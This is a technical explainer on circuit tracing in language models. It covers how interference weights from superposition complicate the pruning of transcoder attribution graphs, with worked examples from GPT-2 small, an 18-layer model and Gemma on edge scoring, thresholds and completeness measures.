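# Telling functional connections from interference when pruning feature graphs in language models

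## Why almost every pair of features is connected

Circuit tracing is a method for describing how a language model arrives at its output. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Circuit tracing represents the steps in between as a graph. The nodes are mostly features, which are directions or learned units inside the model that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning people can state, such as "this is about basketball". The edges show how strongly one feature excites or suppresses another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to follow, for example, how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball".

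Nearly every feature in a language model has some connection to nearly every other. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it, discarding most of the edges before they try to read it. Some of the discarded edges are by-products of how models store features and do nothing useful, but others may be part of how the model works. The two kinds are hard to tell apart, and the explanation starts with how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes information between its layers.

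### The residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something from the result, and "writes" by adding a new vector to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, a score for each token in the vocabulary, from which the model computes probabilities.

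Attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work within a single position. An MLP layer computes many neuron activations, applies a nonlinear function to them, and adds a weighted sum of the results to the stream.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever layer 3 writes is still there for layer 20 to read unless a layer in between cancels it. Every layer therefore has a direct path to every later one. Neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons that have yet to read from it.

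### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them inconvenient as nodes for a graph. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions have to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks trained on synthetic data. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

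Overlap between features causes little error as long as few of them are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, with three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1 and a readout along either of the others gives −1/2. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both false readings, so the plane stores three features perfectly when only one is active. If all three are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and the result is the same as if none were active.

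Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. One tool for this is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network that learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to study how features connect through MLP layers. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream with an encoder vector and writes with a decoder vector. Its activation is the inner product of the stream with the encoder vector, or zero if that number falls below a threshold. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each.

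The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on a given token. Its reconstruction is approximate, with a normalized error of about 11.5%, and the attribution graphs represent the missing part as separate error nodes. In exchange for this error, the transcoder simplifies the analysis by bypassing the nonlinear step inside the MLP layer, so the direct effect of one feature on another's input can be calculated using only multiplication and addition.

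### Virtual weights and edge attributions

Take a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer. Write d(s, ℓ) for the decoder vector that s adds to the stream at layer ℓ, and e(t) for the encoder vector of t. The virtual weight between them is the inner product of everything s writes before t reads with the vector t reads by:

V(s, t) = ( Σ d(s, ℓ) ) · e(t), where the sum runs over the layers ℓ from s's layer to the one just before t's.

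An ordinary single-layer transcoder has only one decoder vector per feature, so the sum has a single term. The virtual weight is a fixed property of the two features and does not depend on the input text.

The edge attribution is what the source contributes to the target on one particular prompt. If a(s) is the activation of the source there, then

A(s, t) = a(s) × w(s, t),

where w(s, t) is the connecting weight. For two features at the same token position, with no attention layer involved, w(s, t) is just the virtual weight. Attention can also carry the source's output to the target. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed at the values it takes on the prompt, which makes those paths linear too, and add them to the weight. With the model's normalization factors also fixed, the edges into a feature, together with its constant bias if it has one, sum to its input before the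 threshold.

Suppose that in two dimensions s writes (0.6, 0.8) and t reads along (1, 0). The virtual weight is 0.6. On a prompt where s has activation 5, the edge attribution is 3. When s is inactive, the edge attribution is zero and the edge is missing from the graph, though the virtual weight is still 0.6.

An attribution graph records one prompt and includes only active features, while the global set of virtual weights covers every pair of features on every possible input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature that a Polish surname feature activates on one input. We can't tell from that input alone whether an English surname feature would have activated it elsewhere. The global weights would answer the question, but there are far too many of them. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, compared with fewer than 4,000 pairs among the 88 features active on one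 token. Ameisen and colleagues also note that two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they never activate together on real text.

A model cannot set all these weights separately. Suppose the stream has 1,000 dimensions and each feature has one vector for reading and one for writing. Ten million features then have 20 billion numbers between them, and these must determine all 50 trillion weights. Setting one weight to a useful value therefore changes a great many others. When features share dimensions, the connections between them do too, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. A weight is exactly zero only if its two vectors are exactly perpendicular, and a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions.

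*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines an interference weight as one that arises in this way and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Other formal definitions exist, and they do not always agree. A functional connection, by contrast, helps the model predict the kind of text it learned from.

### Why a cutoff on size does not work

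The obvious remedy is to keep the large weights and drop the small ones. Some arithmetic with random vectors shows what goes wrong.

If one feature writes exactly along the direction another reads, and both directions have length 1, their overlap is 1. If the two directions are random in n dimensions, their squared overlap follows a Beta(1/2, (n − 1)/2) distribution, a standard result that Zhang (2015) builds on in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*. The mean of that distribution is 1/n, so in a stream of 1,000 dimensions the typical overlap is the square root of 1/1,000, or about 0.03, and is as likely to be negative as positive.

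A cleverer arrangement would barely improve on this average. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound: for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs sum to at least d(d − m)/m. With 10 million directions in 1,000 dimensions, that works out at a mean squared overlap of almost exactly 1/1,000, the same as for random directions. (The bound is for a single set of directions that serves for both reading and writing.)

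A cutoff of 0.1 is well above 0.03 but would still leave many chance connections. Among 10 million random features, roughly 15,000 overlap with any given one by more than 0.1. Zhang also shows that the largest of p such overlaps lies close to √(1 − p^(−2/(n−1))). For 10 million features in 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives 0.178. It is exact only in the limit, and the likely value at this size is slightly lower, about 0.17. A cutoff of 0.2 would remove practically all of a given feature's chance connections, along with every functional connection weaker than 0.2.

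Pruning weak connections could remove a large combined effect. Suppose 88 features are active on a token, all with strength 1 and all unrelated to the feature that reads them. Each adds its chance overlap to the reading. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, but for independent contributions the variances add, so the total has a typical size of √(88/1,000), or about 0.3. That is ten times the typical single overlap and more than the largest single overlap among all 10 million features, even though the largest of the 88 would usually be only about 0.08. Restricting the graph to one prompt doesn't fully solve this problem. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying per-prompt graphs, and such a graph does exclude features that are never active together, but the chance overlaps among the active features remain.

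The total grows even faster when contributions have the same sign. Twenty functional connections of 0.03 each look like interference if judged by size alone, but when they all have the same sign they add up to 0.6, twice the typical chance total from 88 features.

Trained features are not random, so the numbers above are only illustrative and should not be applied to a real model. The average overlap may still be close. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the overlaps between the output vectors for different tokens in four families of open models. They found that the mean squared overlap falls roughly in proportion to 1/width, as it does for random vectors. In their toy models, however, the arrangement is not random, with frequent features spreading out and rarer ones overlapping more.

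Overlap can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia passages. The network placed "December" and "Christmas" in overlapping directions, so that the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other. They call this constructive interference. Under the definition above, a connection that helps like this is functional. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise separates incidental overlap from overlap that reflects real structure in the data. A large overlap in a trained model is therefore not necessarily an accident, and the weak contributions on a given token may not cancel as independent ones would, because features that are active together are often related.

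Pruning connections by size still has two problems. Some interference is large, so a rule that keeps the largest connections will keep some that are useless or harmful. Many weak connections can also matter together, so a rule that drops the smallest can remove something the model depends on. Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes in a small trained transformer.

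Researchers have therefore looked for better criteria than size, such as how often two features are active together or how much of the output a connection accounts for. The most direct check is ablation, which means removing a feature or connection, or replacing its value, and measuring what changes. Even ablation results need careful interpretation. For example, a feature with a threshold of 1 might receive 0.5 from one strong connection and a combined 0.6 from twenty weak ones, which is enough to activate it. In a pruned graph that keeps only the strong connection, the activation appears to come entirely from that connection. Ablating it switches the feature off, which seems to confirm the graph, although the connection alone supplies only half of what the feature needs. Evaluating any rule that drops connections therefore means finding out both which behaviour is lost and which behaviour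 is wrongly attributed to the connections that remain.

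## GPT-2 small: reading connections from transcoder weights

Circuit tracing with transcoders goes back to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, in which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda worked mainly with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, published the same year as the first paper, used transcoders on GPT-2 small in a similar way.

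Most later work uses the attribution graphs introduced by Ameisen and colleagues, who describe the core logic of their method as essentially that of the 2024 method. They replaced the single-layer transcoders with cross-layer ones and pruned edges by their influence on the output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that produces such graphs for open-weight models. In an August 2025 review by five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that cross-layer transcoders generally did better than single-layer ones on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters. The gap was not dramatic, and single-layer transcoders take less memory to train, so both remain in use.

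### Splitting a contribution into two factors

Before transcoders, researchers usually took features from sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct the activations at one point in a model from a small number of active features. To connect a feature before an MLP layer with one after it, they had to trace the connection through the layer's neurons. A neuron may pass a signal on for one prompt and block it for another, so they had to measure the connection again for every prompt.

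A transcoder bypasses the neurons. Let x be the residual stream at the point where a target feature t reads it. The input to t is e(t) · x plus a constant. Since every layer adds to the stream, x is the sum of the token's embedding, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs so far. Take the output of one MLP layer and substitute the transcoder's approximation of it:

MLP output ≈ Σ a(s) d(s) + constant, where the sum runs over the features s of that layer's transcoder.

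The inner product with e(t) is then

e(t) · MLP output ≈ Σ a(s) × (d(s) · e(t)) + constant.

Each source feature s therefore contributes a(s) × (d(s) · e(t)), an input-dependent activation times the input-invariant virtual weight.

The derivation assumes that t is active and that the transcoder's error is small. It also leaves out normalization, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as multiplication by a constant estimated from the activations.

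Replacing d(s) with a token's embedding gives that token's direct effect on t. Ranking the whole vocabulary by this effect produces a de-embedding, which requires no example text. For one feature in the first layer, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

### The path through an attention head

A feature can also affect a feature at a later token position, by way of an attention head. For each pair of positions, a head computes a score α(j, i) that sets how much it copies from position j to position i. It multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix W. The contribution of s at position j to t at position i through this head is

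a(s) × α(j, i) × (W d(s) · e(t)).

Only the last factor is independent of the input. Suppose it is 0.6 and s has activation 4. For the same two features, the contribution is 1.2 if the head's score is 0.5, but 0.024 on a prompt where the score is 0.01.

Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention scores fixed at their values from the prompt. Multiplying e(t) by the transpose of W then gives a vector that acts like an encoder vector at the earlier position, so the tracing can continue backwards from there. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image-generating model, concludes that the connection is a fixed number only on paths through MLP layers alone, and that graphs with frozen attention remain specific to a prompt.

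Freezing the scores also leaves out why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but it has no edge showing that the head attends to that token because "Aunt" came before it. A later extension by OpenMOSS, which Neuronpedia hosts for Qwen3-1.7B, adds attention units as nodes and traces what determines their scores.

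### Searching for the strongest paths

With these formulas, Dunefsky and colleagues search backwards from a feature that is active on a prompt:

1. Run the model and store its activations.
2. Compute the contribution to the target of every earlier transcoder feature at the same position, of every earlier attention head from each position it can copy from, and of the token's embedding.
3. Keep the N largest contributions. Each one starts a path.
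4. Treat the earliest element of each path as the new target, compute what contributes to it, and again keep the N largest for each path.
5. Pool the extended paths, keep the N whose earliest elements contribute most to the original target, and repeat for a chosen number of steps.

Contributions multiply along a path. If r feeds s and s feeds t, the path from r to t contributes a(r) × (d(r) · e(s)) × (d(s) · e(t)). Finally, a second procedure merges the paths into one graph and sums the contributions of paths that share an edge.

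Keeping the top N connections fixes their number but not how much of a feature's input they explain. Suppose N is 5 and a feature receives 0.4 from each of five sources and 0.05 from each of forty others. The search keeps the five and drops half of the input. If only two sources matter, the search still keeps three others. Dunefsky and colleagues note that extra error nodes can represent the omitted paths, which would at least show how much is missing.

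The search can lose connections in two other ways. The published algorithm ranks contributions by their signed value, so it places a strong suppressing contribution below a weak exciting one and usually drops it. The search is also greedy, so it never returns to a path it has discarded. An attention head might contribute only 0.1 in total because one earlier feature adds 2.0 through it and another subtracts 1.9. If the search discards that head, it never finds either feature.

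The method can still often identify what a feature responds to. In nine blind tests, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what randomly chosen features in the ninth layer respond to without seeing any of the text. For one feature, the strongest paths led back to semicolons at the current token and to surnames, years and an opening bracket at earlier ones. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". By their own scoring, five of the nine guesses were right, two were mostly right and two failed. In one of the failures, they guessed that a feature responds to biology, but it responds to scientific subjects in general.

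### The greater-than task

The most detailed test uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied this behaviour in 2023 and found that the MLP in layer 10 plays an important part, so the test's results can be compared with theirs.

Dunefsky and colleagues first ran the path search on a single prompt. It found transcoder features in layer 10 that received their input from earlier features through one attention head in layer 9, which agreed with the earlier account. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked out the layer-10 features whose activation varied most across them.

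For those features, the researchers looked at the fixed weights alone, following the connections from first-layer features through the same attention head. The de-embeddings of the most strongly connected first-layer features had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. This is unlikely to be chance, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers. In this case, the right kind of source could be found from the weights without information about which features were active. But the researchers had used prompts to choose both the target features and the attention head.

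They also compared transcoder features with the MLP's own neurons. They took the 100 features and the 100 neurons with the highest variance over the prompts, set all but the top k to zero, and measured the model's probability for years after the starting year minus its probability for that year and earlier ones. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, though even the full transcoder did not recover all of it. The comparison depends partly on the ranking, since variance may be a better guide to useful features than to useful neurons.

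Performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest this may be because the feature, unlike the top three, raises the scores of all years by about the same amount. That can't be the whole explanation, because the measure only compares the years with one another, so an exactly equal rise would cancel out. The harm presumably comes from small differences between the years or from the feature's effect on the last layer. Ranking features by how much their activity varies therefore gave a high rank to a feature that made the result worse. Dunefsky and colleagues also plotted the curve without this feature, but they could identify it only because they were measuring performance on the task.

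Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the task with cross-layer transcoders and a different selection rule. The researchers built a graph for one prompt, with starting year 1711, and took the 16 strongest features for each of the 10 most likely outputs. Some of these features promote later years, as expected. Another, ranked 14th of 137, promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, the opposite of what the task requires. One feature promotes even years after odd ones, and in ordinary text it activates most strongly before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that combining scores over many prompts might remove such distractors.

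### WeightLens: describing features from their weights

The greater-than study used prompts to decide where to look. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to work without a dataset. Their method, WeightLens, uses the weights to find the tokens that activate a feature, then describes the feature by those tokens.

WeightLens assumes that a fixed connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. It measures this with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the mean. For each feature, it first selects tokens whose embeddings have a direct effect with a z-score above 4 for GPT-2 small, or 4.5 for the newer Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It then finds earlier features whose connections to the feature have a z-score above 3, and adds the tokens that describe them to the candidates. Finally, it runs the model on each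 candidate token by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature.

Many chance connections may reach this last step. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If chance connections followed a normal distribution, about 0.135% of them would pass a z-score cutoff of 3, or about 22 in each earlier layer. A feature in layer 20 would have more than 400 such connections. Unlike a fixed cutoff on size, a z-score adjusts for how widely the weights spread, but with so many pairs an outlier is still weak evidence of a functional connection.

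Using WeightLens, Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. For about 250 features per layer in Gemma, they had a language model compare these descriptions with ones that another language model had written from strongly activating text. Their clarity score measures whether text written to fit a description activates the feature. WeightLens averaged 0.63 on clarity over the ten layers they tabulate, and the stronger of the two baselines averaged 0.50. Their purity score measures whether the feature activates only on what the description covers, and here WeightLens scored lower, at 0.54 against 0.67. A description made of single tokens can be clear and still miss much of what a feature responds to in context.

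These scores apply to descriptions, so they do not show that any particular connection is functional. The score for whether a feature influences the output in the way its description implies was 0.15 or less in every layer, for both WeightLens and the baselines.

Individual cases are more informative about the weights. A layer-20 feature in Gemma responds to "all", yet the tokens with the strongest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. On the prompt "The team completed all", the largest contributions come from the embedding of "all" (8.91) and from a layer-18 feature for the same word (8.03). The link from the layer-18 feature also stands out in the fixed weights. So the weights from other features were a sensible guide to what activates this feature, while the weights from tokens were misleading.

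The validation step can also discard too much. One layer-3 feature responds to Python plotting code and has a strong connection from a layer-2 feature for "plots" and "plotted". WeightLens rejects "plots" because the word alone does not activate the layer-3 feature. The description keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but does not reflect its main use. The connection from "plots" may well help activate the feature when the rest of the code is present, but testing isolated words cannot show whether it does.

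### Does a fixed weight hold in every context?

In a narrow sense, the connection between two features is the same on every prompt, because the weight of the direct path changes only through rescaling by normalization. Ameisen and colleagues were able to interpret some of these weights for arithmetic, where features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for sums such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But they found most of the fixed connections hard to understand, because of interference and because the weights leave out paths through attention.

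The weight also describes the transcoder, which may differ from the model. One of the blind tests involved a feature for the word "caught", whose activation in GPT-2 small was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the values were 16.45 and 9.00. Most of the feature's sensitivity to grammar had disappeared, so reading the transcoder weights could not have fully explained that sensitivity.

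Even an accurate weight does not show how often the model uses the connection. One feature Goodfire found promotes years around 11, and of all the starting years tested, it contributes only when the year is 11. Its weights to the output are the same on every prompt, but they have no effect for the other starting years.

A connection with a large weight can contribute less than one with a small weight if its source feature is rarely active. Suppose one source has a weight of 0.5 and is active on one token in a million, and another has a weight of 0.05 and is active on one in a hundred. With equal activations, the connection with the smaller weight contributes 1,000 times as much on average. Ameisen and colleagues therefore proposed weighting connections by how often their features are active together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the result then depends on the dataset. This is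 a drawback, but some dependence on data is hard to avoid, because a connection is functional only if it helps on the kind of text the model was trained on, and the weights alone do not contain that text.

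## An 18-layer model: keeping edges by their share of influence

The path search on GPT-2 small kept a fixed number of contributions at each step, no matter how much the discarded ones added up to. Ameisen and colleagues instead choose which nodes and edges to keep based on their share of influence on the output. They developed the method on 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, and also used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

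The largest 18L transcoder averages 88 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 1,760 feature nodes, which form about 1.5 million pairs. An edge can only run from an earlier layer to a later one and cannot run from a later token to an earlier one, but roughly half of the pairs meet both conditions.

### Measuring influence through every path

A feature can affect the output directly or through a chain of other features, so a node's importance depends on more than the edges that leave it. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a score that covers every path:

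1. Put the edge attributions in a matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, and replace every entry with its absolute value.
2. Divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry A(t, s) is the share of t's absolute input that comes from s.
3. Define the strength of a path as the product of the shares along it. A² then holds the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Their sum is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
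4. For each node s, average B(o, s) over the output tokens o, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. The result is the influence of s on the output.

The sum in step 3 has finitely many nonzero terms because every edge leads to a later layer, so no path can loop.

Suppose the only output receives +3 from a feature f and −1 from a feature g. An earlier feature h contributes 4 to f, and another, k, contributes 1 to f and 2 to g. This example leaves out whatever activates h and k. In absolute terms, f supplies 0.75 of the output's input and g supplies 0.25, so these are their influences. Feature h supplies 0.8 of the input to f, and k supplies the other 0.2 and all of the input to g. The influence of h is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Feature k has two paths to the output, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4.

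### Removing nodes, then edges

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones as long as their combined influence stays within about 80% of the sum over all nodes. The four scores in the example add up to 2. f and h account for 67.5% of that, and adding k would make it 87.5%, so the rule keeps only f and h. This removes the whole suppressing path from k through g.

The scores sum to more than 1 because each path counts once for every node along it. Keeping 80% of the sum therefore doesn't mean explaining 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues offer the percentage only as a rough guide to how much the pruning loses.

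The edge step starts by recalculating A and the influence scores from the surviving nodes alone. In the example, f now supplies all of the output's remaining input, where before it supplied three quarters. Each edge then gets the score

score(s → t) = A(t, s) × influence(t),

with the token's probability in place of influence(t) when the target is an output token. The rule keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total.

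One ranking covers all the edges in the graph, so the cutoff is much stricter for some targets than for others. An edge that supplies 90% of the input to a feature with influence 0.001 scores 0.0009. An edge that supplies 5% of the input to a feature with influence 0.1 scores 0.005, more than five times as much. A minor feature can therefore stay in the graph after losing the edge that supplies most of its input, while an important feature keeps many of its weak inputs.

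With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, though the figures depend on prompt length. If edges were spread evenly over the nodes, removing nine tenths of the nodes would by itself cut the edges by a factor of about 100. The edge step would then account for the remaining factor of 5, so about four fifths of the edges between surviving nodes would carry only 2% of the score.

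For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can avoid building the full graph. They start from the output, compute the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, update the influence estimates and repeat until they reach a target number of nodes. Some edges are then missing because the procedure never computed them.

### Completeness and replacement

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from nodes that researchers can interpret. Completeness is the average fraction of a node's absolute input that comes from features or input tokens instead of error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence. Replacement is the fraction of influence on the output that traces back through features to input tokens instead of starting at error nodes.

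Replacement is stricter than completeness. If errors supplied 20% of every node's input, completeness would be 0.8. But a path with three steps has three chances to end in an error node, so replacement over such paths would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement. Longer paths probably explain most of that gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores.

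Both scores also apply to pruned graphs, with the removed nodes counted as errors. Ameisen and colleagues report them for an unpruned graph and then watch how far they fall as the threshold tightens. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should complete with "SG", they give these results:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
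| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes 181 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17, or about 0.001 per node. Each of these nodes contributes little, but together they contribute more than the 28 stronger nodes removed next, whose removal reduces completeness by 0.12. The default graph is about a quarter the size of the largest one in the table, and nearly a third of the influence-weighted input to its nodes is unexplained.

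A high score is not evidence that each edge is right. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applied both measures to graphs from 300 conversations, treats the accuracy of individual edges as a separate question that needs interventions. A higher score also doesn't always go with closer agreement in behaviour. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's output, the KL divergence between the two output distributions (zero when they are identical) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

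Scores from different tools may not be comparable either. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for their cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Neuronpedia also gives scores for subgraphs a user assembles by hand. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these scores count only the features the user has grouped, so they measure the user's selection as well as the transcoder.

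### How much the thresholds matter

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

Other researchers have mostly kept the same values. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that implements the algorithm and that Anthropic announced that year. Users can set both thresholds, and the paper's example code uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. Version 0.5.0 of the *circuit-tracer* package, which comes from a fork of the original library, has defaults of 0.8 and 0.98. It traces back from at most 10 output tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, and limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes before pruning.

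The choice of setting greatly affects which edges a reader sees. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graphs for short factual prompts at several settings. One analysis covered 20 prompts and three settings: strict (0.6 for nodes, 0.95 for edges), usual (0.8 and 0.98) and loose (0.9 and 0.99). Of the edges that at least one setting kept, only 2.5% survived all three, and 73% survived just one. Each looser graph contained the stricter ones, so the settings differed only in how far down the ranking they went.

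The results also differed when Parekh tightened one threshold and loosened the other. A setting of 0.6 and 0.99 keeps few nodes but many of the edges between them, while 0.9 and 0.95 does the opposite. Across nine such settings, two graphs of the same prompt shared on average about a third of their combined edges, both for Gemma-2-2B and for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh proposes keeping the edges that appear at every setting. This removes edges that appear only at some thresholds, but all the settings use the same influence scores, so a strong interference edge would still be kept.

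Any rule that scores items separately can also miss some that matter only in combination. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, studied this problem for features, using a different, gradient-based score. For features near the cutoff, they measured how much more of the model's behaviour a pair restored together than the two restored separately, and they moved features with a large surplus up the ranking. Their main task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

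With a budget of 50 features per prompt, this reranking reduced the KL divergence from the original model from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma-2-2B. With 200 features it made no difference. The gains are small next to the variation between prompts, and the test covers only pairs, so it gives little evidence about dozens of weak features acting together. The results show that the order of features near the cutoff matters most when the cutoff is strict. Even the better ranking recovered only about 30% of Llama's preference for the right name with 50 features, and 43% with 200.

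### Contributions that cancel

Taking absolute values causes a different kind of error. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one source, −4.9 from another and +0.4 from a third, for a net input of 0.5. The third edge holds only about 4% of the total absolute input of 10.3. If pruning removes it, the net input falls to 0.1, which is too little to activate the feature if its threshold is 0.3.

Whether the rule drops this edge depends on the rest of the graph. If the feature were the only target, the two large edges would make up 96% of the score. An edge threshold of 0.98 would then keep the third edge, and a threshold of 0.95, as in the example code from Hanna and colleagues, would drop it. In a full graph, the edge's score is 0.039 times the feature's influence. If that influence is 0.01, the score is less than 0.0004 and may well fall below the cutoff. The edge also disappears if its source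 has no other important role and the node step removes it.

After pruning, the feature has one strong excitatory input and one slightly weaker suppressing input. The feature would be off without the source that contributes +5, so in that sense this source explains why the feature is active. But if the two large sources have the same activations on every prompt of this type, and the third is active on only some of them, then the third source determines when the feature is active. Because the pruned graph omits the third source, a reader would naturally attribute the feature's activity to the +5 source, which doesn't vary across these prompts.

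The mistake carries over to earlier nodes. The two large edges together contribute only 0.1, but they pass 96% of the feature's influence back to the nodes behind them, so the node step is more likely to keep those nodes too. Likewise, a node that adds 2 to the output along one path and subtracts 2 along another gets a high influence score even though its total effect is zero.

Signed shares would cause other problems. Dividing the three contributions by their net value gives 10, −9.8 and 0.8, and products of such numbers along a path can grow without limit. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative values to zero as an alternative. The +5 edge would then account for 93% of the input and the +0.4 edge for 7%, but the suppressing edge would disappear from the graph, and the feature would seem to receive 5.4 instead of 0.5.

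The completeness and replacement scores can miss this kind of loss. In the calculation that Lindsey and colleagues describe, the program adds the output of each removed node to the error node at the same layer and position before it takes absolute values. If two removed nodes at the same layer and position contribute +1 and −0.9 to some target, the error edge grows by only 0.1, although pruning removed 1.9 of absolute input. This is a reasonable measure of the missing net input, but it doesn't show that pruning removed two strong, opposing causes.

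Cancellation on a smaller scale may be common. In the earlier example, the chance contributions of 88 unrelated features typically have a net total of about 0.3, while their absolute values add up to about 2.2. Removing 2% of that absolute input would change the net by 0.044, or about 15%, if everything removed had the same sign. The default edge threshold discards 2% across the whole graph, not 2% of each feature's input, so the loss for a given feature could be smaller or much larger.

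### What a graph of one prompt can show

Even before pruning, the graph of a prompt includes only connections between features that are both active on that prompt. A feature for chess openings and one for tax law might have a strong connection by chance, but if no text activates both, the connection never appears in a graph or affects the model.

However, an edge between two active features looks the same whether training shaped it to be useful or it is a side effect of shared dimensions. Its influence score has no sign, so an edge that makes the correct next token less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely. The score also weights outputs by the model's own probabilities, so a high score means that an edge contributed to what the model predicted, even if the prediction was wrong.

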